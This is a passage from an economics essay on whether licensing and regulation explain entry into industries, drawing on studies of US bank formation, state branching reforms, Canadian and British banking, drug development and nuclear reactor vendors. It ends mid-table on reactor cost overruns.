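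Part of large companies' advantage comes from the cost of waiting. The Institute of Medicine cites an estimate that each successful drug costs $403 million, including spending on failures, or $802 million after adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere during development. About half of the total is therefore the cost of having money tied up for years. A large company can pay for trials out of its current sales, whereas a small one may have to raise more money from investors every year or two. A large company can also survive the failure of a single drug more easily.

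Temin identified a difficulty with royalties: a patent owner who licensed several competing manufacturers in the 1950s would have had to charge them royalties equal to most of the drug's price. Selling to one buyer avoids this, because a company with exclusive rights can set a high price itself and share the profit with the inventor. The modern division of labour lets a company earn money from a discovery without building a sales force.

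But small companies do not always sell. Emerging companies both originated and launched 40 percent of new American drugs in 2020, significantly more than five to ten years earlier, according to research by the data company IQVIA cited in Citeline's *More Small Biotechs Are Launching Drugs On Their Own*. Their share of discoveries must have been higher, because the figure excludes drugs that they originated but larger companies launched.

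The industry has remained active since then. IQVIA (2026) counted 79 new active substances that reached patients somewhere in the world in 2025, 30 of them available only in China. This is a global total and should not be used as a count of American approvals. Research and development deals between drug companies also rose that year, which suggests that companies still commonly divide the work between them.

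Strict approval rules encourage this arrangement by making the last stage of development very expensive. They are not the only cause, since large sales forces gave companies like Pfizer an advantage even before 1962. Patents also matter, because without them a buyer could simply copy what a small company is trying to sell.

The possibility of a sale makes it easier to found a drug company, but the cost of approval still reduces what a buyer can pay. Suppose a drug would earn $900 million after launch and its remaining trials would cost $600 million, both adjusted for delay and the risk of failure. A buyer could pay up to $300 million for it. If stricter rules raised the cost of the trials to $800 million, that maximum would fall to $100 million. A founder who needed $200 million to reach that stage would no longer have a reason to start.

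## Statistical models of why new banks stopped opening

Almost no new American banks opened after the financial crisis of 2007–09, whereas small drug companies kept appearing after approval became expensive. An average of 185 banks opened each year from 1960 to 2006, compared with fewer than seven from 2010 to 2024. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, points out that openings had recovered after every earlier downturn since 1960. New banks made up about 2.5 percent of all banks at each peak, but there has been no such peak since 2009.

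| Period | New banks per year |
|---|---|
| 1960–2006 | 185 |
| 2011–16 | 1 |
| 2017–22 | 10 |
| 2023 | 9 |
| 2024 | 6 |
| 2025 | 4 |
| 2026 | 7 by mid-September |

The figures for 2011–22, 2024 and 2025 come from American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?*, and the latest from Reosti (2026), in *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens*.

Many bankers and politicians blamed regulation. In 2009 the FDIC extended the period for which a new bank had to keep to its approved business plan from three years to seven, and in 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation. But the economy was also weak and interest rates were close to zero, which made banking less profitable. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes, so economists have built statistical models to try.

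### The county model

*Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014, revised 2016), a Federal Reserve paper, uses data on about 3,100 counties from 1976 to 2013. It has nearly 118,000 observations, one for each county in each year, and no bank opened in 97 percent of them.

The model is an ordered probit. It gives each county a score each year for how profitable a new bank would be there. The score is a weighted sum of population, incomes, the national interest rate and other conditions, plus a random term for everything else. If the score is below a certain threshold, no bank opens. Above it one bank opens, and above higher thresholds two or more. The weights and thresholds are estimated to best match the banks that actually opened. Each major banking law is represented by a variable that is 0 before the law and 1 from then on. The last of these variables becomes 1 in 2010, the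 year of the Dodd-Frank Act.

Adams and Gramlich started their counterfactual with 2006, the last year before the crisis affected banking. Their model predicted 136 new banks for that year, close to the actual 145. They then put in the interest rate, incomes and other conditions of 2013 but left the 2010 switch off, as though there had been no new regulation. The prediction fell to 34, so economic conditions alone would have caused 75 percent of the decline.

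Regulation could still have caused more than 25 percent of the decline. When Adams and Gramlich kept the conditions of 2006 and turned the switch on, the predicted number of new banks fell from 136 to nine, or 94 percent. The 75 and 94 percent add up to more than 100 because many founders had more than one reason to stay out. If weak conditions deterred 75 percent of founders, and whatever the switch represents deterred 94 percent of the rest, only about two of the 136 banks would open.

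The switch applies to every county from 2010 onwards, so it combines the effect of regulation with that of anything else that changed nationally at about the same time, such as greater fear of risk or extra harm from interest rates near zero. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none to 93 percent of the decline.

The interest rate and federal law are the same in every county in a given year, so the evidence on their effects comes from only 38 years, however many counties the data cover. The number of counties does help to measure the effects of population and income, which differ from county to county.

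### How much depends on interest rates

New banks are unusually sensitive to short-term interest rates. When rates fall, they have no older loans still earning the higher rates, as established banks do. In their first year, new banks held 22 percent of their assets as federal funds (overnight loans to other banks), compared with less than 4 percent at small established banks.

Adams and Gramlich measured the interest rate in logarithms, so each halving of the rate, whether from 10 to 5 percent or from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, has the same effect on a county's score. On this scale, the fall from about 5 percent in 2006 to 0.1 percent in 2013 is more than three times as large as the fall from the 1981 peak of 16.4 percent to 5 percent, but in percentage points it is less than half as large. The share of the decline in new banks that economic conditions explain depends heavily on the use of logarithms.

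| Version of the model | Data from 1999 | Data from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 75% | 76% |
| Estimated only on data up to 2009 | 74% | 75% |
| Interest rate in percentage points | 52% | 31% |
| Conditions of the previous year | −1% | 13% |

"At least 75 percent" is too firm a summary of Adams and Gramlich's results. They treat the version in percentage points as a lower bound and consider the one based on the previous year's conditions implausible. Most of their other versions give between 61 and 86 percent. The rate had also not fallen below 1.1 percent before the crisis, so they had little evidence of how new banks respond to lower rates.

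Interest rates have since risen, which allows a test of the model. By July 2023 the Federal Reserve's target was above 5 percent, yet only nine banks opened that year. The model predicts the same number for the healthy economy of 2006 with the switch left on. The match may be partly luck, since other conditions had changed too. Still, whatever the switch captured seems to have outlasted the low interest rates. It could be regulation or something the model leaves out, such as technology.

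Rules that apply only to new banks, such as the FDIC's seven-year rule, are unlikely to fully explain why new banks stopped opening. Established banks also largely stopped opening branches in new markets after the crisis, and from 1990 to 2013 their expansion rose and fell almost exactly in step with the number of new banks. Stricter capital or mortgage rules, however, could have discouraged both groups.

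The FDIC later reversed that rule, cutting the period back to three years in April 2016, according to American Banker's *FDIC Sees Multiple De Novo Applications After Process Change*. Openings rose from about one a year to ten, which suggests that the rule had kept some founders out. But the Federal Reserve had begun to raise interest rates a few months earlier, so the reversal may explain only part of the increase.

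### The national model

Jones and colleagues had another decade of data and included technology. They used national figures for each year from 1960 to 2023 and a Poisson regression, a method for explaining counts of events:

expected number of new banks = exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₈x₈)

The eight x terms are the possible causes, and the b terms measure their effects. Because the formula is exponential, a given change in one cause multiplies the expected number of new banks by the same factor, whatever the values of the other causes.

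The model predicts 182 new banks a year when every cause is at its average. The actual average was about 138. The prediction is higher partly because the calculation applies a tax break for small banks to the whole period, although the tax break began in 1997. The table shows how the prediction changes when one cause moves by a standard deviation, roughly its typical distance from its average.

| Cause | One standard deviation higher | One standard deviation lower |
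|---|---|---|
| Private investment in information technology (IT) | −88 | +172 |
| Average capital of new banks at opening | −57 | +82 |
| Pages in the Federal Register | −34 | +42 |
| Federal funds interest rate | +75 | −53 |
| Economic growth | +20 | −18 |

The increases and decreases differ in size because the effects multiply. A change in IT investment that removes 88 of 182 banks leaves 94, or 52 percent. An equal change in the opposite direction divides 182 by 0.52, which gives about 350.

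Jones and colleagues therefore attribute the recent decline mainly to technology. A large bank can spread the cost of software over millions of customers, and online banking lets it serve a town where it has no branch. Small towns that once had room for a new local bank may no longer need one. People have also moved from rural areas to cities, where a new bank faces more competition. Investors who want to enter a growing city can buy a small rural bank and open a branch in the city, which adds a competitor there without a new charter.

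At 2023 values, the model predicts 16 new banks, compared with the nine that opened. The study gives two figures for how many more would open if both regulatory causes, Federal Register pages and opening capital, fell by one standard deviation: 13 in its results and "about five to six" in its conclusions. The model yields the first figure. Fewer pages multiply the number of new banks by 224/182, or 1.23, and lower opening capital multiplies it by 264/182, or 1.45. Together they raise it by 79 percent, which adds about 13 to the predicted 16. The smaller figure would be right if the starting point were the actual recent average of just under seven new banks a year.

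Either way, openings would stay far below 185 a year. But a 79 percent increase is substantial, and in average conditions the same easing would add about 143 banks a year. Easing adds so few in 2023 because the other causes had already reduced openings to a very small number, and the 79 percent applies to that number.

### Doubts about the technology result

Sixty-four yearly observations are few for separating the effects of eight causes, especially when several of the causes follow long trends. IT investment grew enormously over the period, but so did many other things that could discourage new banks, such as the size of the largest banks and the range of substitutes for a bank account. A regression on national data can easily attribute the effect of one rising trend to another.

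When Jones and colleagues added the share of bank customers who use online or mobile banking, that share had a significant negative effect on openings, but IT investment and labour force participation no longer did. This partly supports their explanation, because digital banking is a more direct measure of the competition new banks face. However, the share was zero until the mid-1990s and then rose, so it could also reflect other changes of the past thirty years. Internet access had a positive effect on openings, so technology may also have helped some founders.

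Regulation is even harder to measure. The Federal Register covers the whole federal government, so a page count gives a long rule about power plants as much weight as an equally long one about bank lending. A rule that makes banking easier also adds pages. Adams and Gramlich considered counting only pages of banking rules but decided against it, because uncertainty about how officials will apply a rule may also deter founders. Their switch allows for that uncertainty, but it also captures everything else that changed in 2010.

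Opening capital is a condition of the licence, because regulators decide how much a new bank must raise before it opens. It is therefore more closely tied to entry licensing than the other regulatory measure, and it also has the larger effect. But the capital figure is an average for the banks that opened. Suppose that online competition stops small rural banks from opening while a few well-funded city banks still open. Average capital then rises as the number of openings falls, even if no regulator has changed a requirement. A decline caused by technology could therefore appear in the model as an effect of capital. The average also has a problem if regulators do demand more capital, because it leaves out the founders who cannot raise it, and they are the people the rule affects most.

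There is better evidence that the capital requirement itself rose. Seay and Mangulabnan (2026) of S&P Global report that founders could start a bank with as little as $10 million before the crisis, but that regulators have since typically asked for at least $20 million. The founders of BankMiami, which opened in 2025, were stuck below a target of $32.5 million for six months. By comparison, the median state application fee in 2010 was only $3,000.

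Investors still own the capital they put into a bank, so unlike a fee, it costs them only the return they give up. If a bank must raise an extra $10 million on which it can earn 4 percent, and its investors could earn 10 percent elsewhere, the requirement costs them $600,000 a year. In the free-entry model, that would be part of the cost of the licence. It could well determine whether a bank opens if the bank expects to lose money in its first few years.

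Both studies also found that established small banks' running costs did not rise relative to their assets after the crisis, although one might expect a rise if compliance had become much more expensive. This is weak evidence about entry because it comes from banks that already had staff and customers, not from founders who gave up on opening a bank.

### Applications since 2025

Regulators appointed in 2025 have tried to make entry easier, which offers a more direct test than another regression would. *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026), published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reports national charter applications and approvals.

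| Period | Applications per year | Approvals per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–99 | 81 | 70 |
| 2000–09 | 45 | 34 |
| 2010 | 15 | 9 |
| 2011–24 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 18 | 7 |
| 2026, to 5 August | 22 | 14 |

Almost all of the earlier collapse in new banks came from a lack of applications, not refusals. Regulators approved 83 percent of applications from 1990 to 2009 and 52 percent, or 25 out of 48, from 2011 to 2024. At the old rate they would have approved 40, only 15 more in 14 years.

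Founders may have stayed away because they expected to be refused. Jonathan Gould, the current Comptroller, said that regulators had signalled for more than a decade that applicants "need not apply" (OCC, 2026). Gould was promoting a change of policy, but the number of applications gives his claim some support. It rose from one in 2024 to 18 in 2025, and neither technology nor demography changes that quickly. Many applicants appeared once officials seemed willing to approve them, as had happened under Comptroller Saxon in the 1960s.

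Most of these applicants do not want to open an ordinary local bank, though. Of the 40 applications since the start of 2025, 23 involved digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, according to remarks by Gould reported in ABA Banking Journal. The Genius Act, a law on digital currencies that Congress passed in 2025, gave such companies a new reason to seek a charter. The other 17 applications amount to about 11 a year, which is three times the average for 2011–24 but a quarter of the average for the 2000s.

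An ordinary bank also needs deposit insurance. The FDIC received eight applications for it in all of 2025 and six in March 2026 alone, according to American Banker's *Florida de novo group set to exit the starting blocks*. Regulators have also relaxed their capital demands a little. Seay and Mangulabnan found that since the start of 2025 the FDIC had approved two banks with less than $20 million in capital, compared with one in 2023 and 2024 combined.

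Openings have recovered much less than applications. Seven banks had opened in 2026 by mid-September, and Reosti expected two more within months. If both open by December, the year's total will be nine, the same as in 2023. That is about one new bank for every 470 insured institutions the FDIC counted in mid-2026.

It is too early to conclude that easier policy has failed, because founders need time to raise money and hire managers after they apply. The FDIC's *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), issued in August, promises qualified applicants a contingent decision within 120 days and approval within the following 12 months. Many banks that apply under these procedures will not open before 2027 or 2028.

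In the Kansas City model, easing both regulatory causes by one standard deviation would raise openings from nine a year to about 16, which is a rough guide to what to expect by then. Further growth in IT investment would lower that number. If 50 or more ordinary banks opened each year without an exceptional economic boom, the model would have greatly underestimated how much regulators had held back entry.

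## States and countries with different rules

Interest rates and technology change across a whole country at once, so it is hard to separate their effects from those of regulation using national data. Comparing two places with different rules over the same years removes much of the effect of the changes they share. These comparisons also suggest that some barriers to entry increase the number of firms, and that removing such a barrier can reduce it.

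### Branching restrictions

Most American states once limited where a bank could open branches, and some passed "unit banking" laws, which allowed each bank only one office. Kroszner and Strahan trace these restrictions to the money that early states made from chartering banks. A state earned no charter fees from another state's banks, so it kept them out. Within its borders, it could create local monopolies and take part of their profits.

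The restrictions lasted long after states had stopped relying on this revenue. *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* (Jayaratne and Strahan, 1997) reports that only 14 states allowed statewide branching in 1975, and 12 prohibited branches entirely. The rest allowed branching with limits. Until 1982, for example, a Pennsylvania bank could open branches only in its home county and neighboring counties.

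Such a law has opposite effects on local and national numbers, as a simple identity shows:

number of banks = (number of towns × banks per town) / towns per bank

Suppose a country has 1,000 towns with three banks each. Under a unit banking law, each bank serves only one town, so there are 3,000 banks. If the country repeals the law, banks may move into other towns. Suppose each town then has four banks and the average bank operates in six towns. The country now has about 667 banks, or 78 percent fewer, although every customer has more banks to choose from.

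Unit banking also made chartering decisions more important. A bank in the next town could not open a branch, so a town could gain a competitor only if someone obtained a new charter. A needs test could then protect the existing bank from the only new rivals the branching law allowed.

Some investors got around the laws by forming a holding company that owned several separate banks. In 1956 Congress stopped holding companies from buying banks in another state without that state's permission, and no state gave permission until 1978.

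### Canada's nationwide banks

Canada let banks open branches throughout the country, and it had around eleven banks from 1920 to 1980. The United States had more than 13,000 in the 1930s. Its population was roughly twelve times Canada's, so with the same number of banks per person it would have had about 130.

Canada's banking system could have been more like the American one. In 1869 the country's finance minister proposed local banks on the American model. The largest bank supported the plan, but all the others opposed it, and the minister resigned (Bordo, Redish and Rockoff, 2011, *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*).

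Canada had so few banks partly because of branching and partly because it restricted entry. Only the federal government could charter a bank, and by 1900 a new one needed $500,000 in subscribed capital. That year, the United States cut its minimum for a national bank in a small town to $25,000. Bordo and colleagues describe Canadian banking as in many respects a cartel, in which the government limited entry and the bankers' association policed its members. Canadian charters remained hard to get until 1967. Both the branching and entry rules therefore contributed to the gap between 130 and 13,000, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

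Allowing banks to open branches did not immediately produce a handful of national banks either. Canada had 35 chartered banks when it became a federation in 1867. *A Comparison of the Stability and Efficiency*, Bordo and Redish's study of the two countries' banking systems, attributes the later national banks to a wave of mergers after 1900. Failures also contributed. The Sovereign Bank became insolvent in the crash of autumn 1907. When it failed the following January, twelve other banks guaranteed its debts and divided up its branches, so many of its offices stayed open.

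Bordo and colleagues report that from 1880 to 1980, the gap between the interest that Canada's few banks charged and paid was no wider than in the United States, and that their returns on equity were similar. They suggest that American banks had higher costs because their system was less stable, which could hide some of the effect of weaker competition in Canada. They do not extend this conclusion beyond 1980. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Way of the North* reports that the six largest Canadian banks came to hold 96 percent of deposits, and that some Canadians complained of high charges and scarce credit.

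### How the states repealed their laws

American states offer a better test than Canada because they shared a currency, a central bank and most federal banking law. Thirty-eight of them relaxed their limits on in-state branching between 1970 and 1994. Typically, a state first let holding companies turn the banks they owned or bought into branches, and later let banks open new branches anywhere in the state.

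States also began to admit banks from elsewhere. In 1978 Maine offered entry to holding companies from any state that would admit Maine's, but no state accepted until 1982. By 1992 every state except Hawaii had a similar law. Congress completed the change with the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, which let banks and holding companies enter other states without those states' permission and, from 1997, operate branches across state lines.

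The states acted at different times, so researchers can compare those that had just changed their laws with those that had not. Kroszner and Strahan use the equation

y = α + β + γ₁B + γ₂I + ε

Here y is an outcome in one state in one year, such as the market share of small banks. The term α is the effect of whatever affected all states that year, and β is the effect of lasting differences between that state and others. B is 0 until the state allows statewide branching and 1 afterwards, and I is defined the same way for interstate banking. The two γ terms therefore measure the change that followed each reform, and ε is everything else.

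After Pennsylvania relaxed its branching law in 1982, the share of loans that its banks wrote off rose by about 0.3 percentage points. The share rose by 0.7 points in states that had not changed their laws during the period, so Pennsylvania's banks did 0.4 points better than the comparison would predict. Without that comparison, the reform would seem to have made lending worse.

### Fewer banks nationally, about as many locally

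The long decline in the number of American banks began in the early 1980s, as the states were repealing their laws. It came mainly from mergers, not from a lack of new banks. About 160 banks opened each year from 1985 to 1996 (1,928 in total), an annual entry rate of roughly 1.3 percent. That rate was lower than in the 1970s but about twice the average for 1936–62, when the total number of banks hardly changed.

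National chains grew quickly after the Riegle-Neal Act. Ten banks had branches in more than one state in 1994, and 387 did by 2005. The number of branches outside their banks' home states rose from 328 to about 28,000, almost 40 percent of all bank offices.

Some of the mergers only turned a holding company's separate banks into branches of a single bank, so the number of independent firms fell by less than the number of charters did.

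Kroszner and Strahan measured local competition with a concentration index that adds up squared market shares. It averaged 1,909 across metropolitan areas between 1976 and 1994, about what five equal banks would produce. The index fell by 19 points after branching reform and by 79 after interstate reform, but neither change is statistically significant. Even at the upper end of the usual margin of error, branching reform would have raised it by only about 100 points. Mergers mostly joined banks from different places, and most states had always let banks expand within their own city.

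These metropolitan averages show that cities did not lose much competition, but they leave out small towns, where unit banking had protected local banks most. A chain entering a town with one bank could have opened a competing bank or bought the existing one, which would have left the town with one bank.

The regressions also don't measure the number of banks directly. The closest outcome is the share of each state's banking assets held by banks with less than $100 million. That share fell by 3.1 percentage points after branching reform, from an average of about 20 percent, and by a further 1.2 points after interstate reform, although the second estimate is less certain. The two reforms account for about half of the decline in small banks' share from 1976 to 1994, and it would be reasonable to expect that they also explain only part of the fall in the number of banks.

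### Which banks survived

If branching laws protected weak banks, repealing them should have made the average bank more efficient. Jayaratne and Strahan estimated what American banking would have looked like from 1978 to 1992 if every state had followed the same rules.

| | Neither kind of expansion allowed | Statewide branching only | Branching and interstate banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans written off, as a share of all loans | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
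| Running costs, as a share of assets | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Average interest rate on loans | 11.5% | 11.1% | 10.8% |

The results for branching are fairly robust. Write-offs fell relative to the comparison states in 31 of the 33 states that changed their laws, and the effect remained after controlling for the kinds of loans that banks made. The further gains from interstate banking disappear after controlling for each state's business cycle. Two thirds of the states first let in out-of-state banks between 1985 and 1988, so few states were left to compare them with.

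Banks may have improved because managers worked harder, or because good banks took customers from bad ones. To test the second explanation, Jayaratne and Strahan ranked each state's banks by profitability in the year before branching reform and tracked the most profitable ones, which together held about half of all assets. Over the next six years, this group's share of assets rose from 51.3 to 59.8 percent. An equivalent group gained 1.8 points during the six years before reform.

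Differences between states also suggest that some of the thousands of American banks survived only because better ones could not reach their customers. In 1980, banks with above-average profits held slightly less than half of the assets in unit banking states, but about 70 percent in states that had allowed branching since at least the 1930s. By 1994, after the unit banking states had changed their laws, the gap had disappeared.

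### Why the timing matters

States chose when to repeal their laws, which could distort the comparison. If they acted when their banks were doing badly, for example, a natural recovery might look like an effect of the reform. Kroszner and Strahan found no sign that economic conditions or changes in banking predicted when a state would act. In several southern states, the timing was also partly outside the legislature's control, because in the mid-1980s the Comptroller of the Currency used an old federal law to let national banks branch wherever savings institutions could.

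Technology is a more serious problem because it could have caused both the repeal and some of the mergers that followed. The United States had hardly any cash machines in 1970, but 18,500 by 1980 and 61,000 by 1985. Money market funds also gave savers an alternative to the local bank. As customers depended less on a nearby office, a local monopoly became less valuable, and small banks had less reason to defend the laws that protected it. The same inventions helped large banks serve distant customers.

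Small banks' share of the country's banking assets was already falling under the old laws, from 24 percent in 1960 to 17 percent in 1980. It then fell much more steeply, to 4 percent by 2000. Repeal could explain the steeper fall, but so could faster technological change.

The equation removes the effect of a new technology only if the technology affects every state equally. Cash machines may have mattered more in a state full of small banks than in one that already had large chains, and the estimate of the law's effect could include that difference. The equation also compares states that repealed their laws late with states that repealed them early. If mergers continue for many years after a reform, the early states are still changing because of their own repeal, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened in the late states without one.

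Even a perfect estimate of the effect of repealing branching limits would apply only to repeal in the 1970s and 1980s. If states had allowed branching in 1950, when a bank needed staff and paper records at every office, national chains might have grown more slowly and more small banks might have survived.

### Reactor owners after electricity markets opened

Ownership of American nuclear reactors became concentrated in a similar way. For decades, reactors belonged to regulated utilities, each with the exclusive right to supply electricity in its area. Most owned only one or two reactors. The state set prices that covered a utility's costs, so it lost little if a reactor was often out of service.

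In the late 1990s many states opened their wholesale electricity markets and encouraged utilities to sell their power stations. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, report that almost half of the country's 103 reactors went to independent companies, and that the three largest owners came to control more than a third of nuclear capacity. The average reactor once shared its operator with fewer than three others, but by 2009 with more than six.

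All of these reactors needed a federal operating licence before and after the sales, so a change in entry licensing did not cause the consolidation. The cost of meeting the licence's terms may have encouraged companies to run many reactors together, but state rules had previously kept ownership divided. As in banking, the old system protected companies in their own territories and left the country with more firms.

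Davis and Wolfram compared 48 reactors that utilities sold between 1999 and 2007 with 55 that they did not. They measured each reactor's output as a percentage of what its design allowed. Comparing the two groups month by month, they found that a sale raised output by 6.5 percentage points. The estimate rose to about 10 points when they compared each reactor with its own past, because the sold reactors had performed worse than the others before the sale. The gain came mainly from fewer and shorter shutdowns.

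Poor earlier performance could also exaggerate the effect, since a reactor that has just had an unusually bad period will probably improve no matter who owns it. Ten reactors were out of service for more than a year between 1996 and 1998, and utilities later sold seven of them. Davis and Wolfram found similar results when they excluded the reactors with long shutdowns. Geography is harder to allow for because most of the sold reactors were in the Northeast and Midwest, while two thirds of the others were in the South, where fewer states had opened their markets.

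Reactors performed better mainly because their new owners sold electricity at market prices and lost money whenever a reactor stopped. Having fewer owners explains very little of the improvement. Automatic emergency shutdowns, a rough measure of safety, did not become more common. The evidence supports opening the market, but it does not show that a regulator could improve reactor performance simply by reducing the number of companies that run reactors.

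### New banks in Britain since 2013

Britain tried to increase the number of banks by making banking licences easier to get. According to Retail Banker International, in April 2013 its regulators simplified the application process and relaxed capital and liquidity rules for new banks, in a market that four or five large banks had long dominated.

They also introduced an option called mobilisation, which *How banks are authorised in the UK* (Senior, Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) describes as authorisation with restrictions. A new bank receives its licence before it is ready to operate fully, and uses that certainty to raise money, hire staff and buy computer systems. *Lower barriers hasten new mortgage lender launches* (Mortgage Solutions, 2014) reports that three of the first five banks authorised under the new system took this route.

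Mobilisation reduces the amount a founder can lose on a bank that never opens. A founder who has a 50 percent chance of approval and must spend the whole fixed cost F first will apply only if success would earn at least 2F. If the founder can instead spend a quarter of F before the decision and the rest only after approval, the expected cost falls to 0.625F, and earnings of 1.25F are enough. The regulator can therefore make entry much easier without approving a larger share of applicants.

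The Bank of England's *New banks authorised since 2013* lists 69 banks up to 1 November 2026.

| | Authorised since April 2013 | Still authorised |
|---|---|---|
| New British banks | 40 | 28 |
| Branches and subsidiaries of overseas banks | 29 | 24 |

The total overstates how many businesses founders started from scratch. Four of the first five banks belonged to overseas groups, which already had capital and customers elsewhere. Among the British banks, 30 percent have lost or given up their authorisation. The Bank does not state why, and the reasons could include failure, a merger or a decision not to open. Some of the remaining banks have been authorised for only a few years, so it is too early to tell whether they will last.

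Regulators refused none of the 55 applications they received in the first six years, according to the Bank of England's *Decisions on applications to become a bank*. At least nine applicants withdrew. Officials discuss proposals with founders before they apply, so founders may drop weak ones without a formal refusal.

Entry has slowed since then. Senior and colleagues counted 46 new banks by September 2019, about seven a year. If the two counts use the same definition, 23 more followed in the next seven years, or about three a year. Some of the early founders may have been waiting for easier rules, like some of those who applied to Comptroller Saxon in the 1960s. Later founders also had to compete with the banks that had just opened.

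Without a count from before 2013, these figures cannot show how much the reform increased entry. A comparison with the United States gives some indication, because interest rates were close to zero in both countries. British regulators approved 23 banks between April 2013 and February 2017. About 13 of these were new British banks, if overseas groups owned the same share of them as of the full list. The United States, with roughly five times Britain's population, gained about one new bank a year from 2011 to 2016. Low interest rates alone therefore do not seem to explain why American entry collapsed. But the United States already had more than 5,000 banks, many of them serving small businesses and local savers, so British founders may have found gaps in the market that existing banks had already filled in the United States.

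## Why there were so few nuclear reactor makers

One federal law has governed reactor licensing in every state since private companies began to build reactors, so we can learn little about its effects by comparing states. The main evidence is the order of events. If licensing kept the number of vendors small, companies should have given up when licences became harder to get, not when demand fell or technologies failed.

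### How a reactor gets its licence

The 1954 Act originally licensed reactors in two steps. A reactor's future operator submitted a preliminary design to get a construction permit, built the plant while engineers finished the detailed design, and then applied for an operating licence.

This let construction start early, but if the safety rules changed before the plant was finished, the owner might have to redo completed work. If the operating licence came late, the owner paid interest on a plant that earned nothing.

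In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added another licensing route. A vendor can have a standard design certified before anyone orders it, which is a form of product approval. A buyer can apply for a combined licence to build and run the reactor, which settles most safety questions before construction begins. The older two-step route is still available. It was the only route when American vendors entered the market, sold nearly all their reactors and stopped getting orders.

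### Fourteen would-be vendors

The government worked hard to bring companies into the industry. From 1955, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran a demonstration programme in which utilities proposed plants and the AEC offered research, fuel or the reactor itself. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) puts the AEC's spending on civilian power reactor research between 1954 and 1972 at $12.7 billion in 2010 prices. In 1957, Congress limited how much a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident. General Electric and Westinghouse had testified that they would not sell commercial reactors without such protection.

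Fourteen companies tried to become reactor vendors. Six never got beyond proposals, and four others, including Allis-Chalmers and General Atomics, worked on experimental or demonstration reactors. Only General Electric, Westinghouse, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering sold commercial reactors after the programme. Hibbs's count of about half a dozen vendors may include one or two of the companies that built only demonstration plants.

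According to Gillespie and colleagues, the field had narrowed to these four by 1963. Strict licensing probably wasn't the reason, because the AEC was promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it. For example, when Detroit Edison and its partners proposed a fast breeder reactor, the AEC's own safety advisers wanted more research first, but the AEC's contract for the project took effect before the licensing hearings had finished. The reactor started in 1963 and had a core meltdown in 1966.

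Many of the losing designs worked badly. A sodium-cooled plant at Hallam, Nebraska, had equipment failures, and the AEC gave up on the concept in 1964. An organic-cooled reactor in Piqua, Ohio, started two years late. The AEC then concentrated its research money on light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as the coolant. The government therefore helped decide which vendors survived, but mainly through subsidies, not by refusing licences.

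### Fixed prices and the order boom

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* (Vine, 2011) describes it as the first nuclear plant that a utility chose on purely economic grounds, without government aid. Westinghouse soon offered similar "turnkey" contracts, under which the vendor delivered a finished plant and paid for any cost overrun. By mid-1966, when they stopped selling plants this way, the two companies had sold 13 or 14, depending on whether one counts a contract with a price cap.

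General Electric and Westinghouse lost heavily on their turnkey contracts, but they gained a lead that lasted for decades. Other companies that wanted to sell reactors could not match the prices or absorb such losses. A smaller company would have struggled to enter on those terms even if licences had been free. But the contracts did not close the market completely, since Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering won orders soon after the turnkey period, under the same licensing law.

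Utilities ordered 75 plants within four years of the Oyster Creek announcement, in what became known as the "Great Bandwagon Market". In the year and a half after the fixed-price offers ended, they ordered 44 plants on contracts that made the buyer pay for overruns. They had almost no evidence of what a plant would cost. By the time Oyster Creek began operating in late 1969, about 45 utilities had ordered or built reactors.

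This timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that licensing kept the number of vendors at four. Demand was growing fast, and utilities were getting permits for dozens of plants. If the licence had been the main barrier, there should at least have been applications to build other vendors' reactors. The main barrier seems instead to have been that a new vendor had to develop a design, build factories and persuade utilities to trust it, all within a few years.

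### Orders stopped before Three Mile Island

Reactor orders had almost stopped by the end of 1975. Utilities ordered only nine more over the rest of the century, and cancelled all nine. Construction starts also ended before March 1979, when part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident therefore cannot have caused the original halt, although people often date the end of the boom to it.

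Falling growth in electricity demand fits the dates better. Demand grew by 6 to 7 percent a year before the oil embargo of 1973–74 and by about 3 percent a year afterward. Between 1972 and 1977, official projections of peak demand in 1990 fell from 1,056 gigawatts to 866. The difference equals the output of about 190 large reactors. Coal and gas plants would have met much of that demand, but utilities needed far fewer new plants of every kind.

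Interest rates also rose. Higher rates add more to the cost of a nuclear plant than a gas plant, because most of a nuclear plant's cost comes before it sells any electricity. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over six years and borrows at 5 percent, interest adds about 16 percent to the cost by the time the plant opens. Doubling either the interest rate or the construction time raises that to about 35 percent, and doubling both raises it to 87 percent. Plants completed after 1975 took, on average, more than twice as long to build as those completed earlier.

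Orders might have resumed without the accident, since demand growth recovered in 1977 and 1978. The accident also led the NRC to require changes to plants already under construction. Vine counts about 120 cancelled reactors and attributes them to the events of the 1970s as a whole, including the accident.

Licensing could still have been a cause of the halt in 1975. The AEC had been adding to its safety rules since the late 1960s, a 1969 environmental law had raised the cost of choosing a site, and the NRC took over licensing in January 1975. All of these changes could have discouraged utilities by making plants more expensive.

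### How much of the cost came from safety rules

The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) compared what utilities expected their plants to cost with what they eventually paid. Gillespie and colleagues reproduce the EIA's figures, which are in dollars per kilowatt of capacity at 1982 prices. They are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if construction took a single night.

| Construction began | Plants | Estimate at the start | Final cost | Final cost divided by estimate |
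|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 2.9 |
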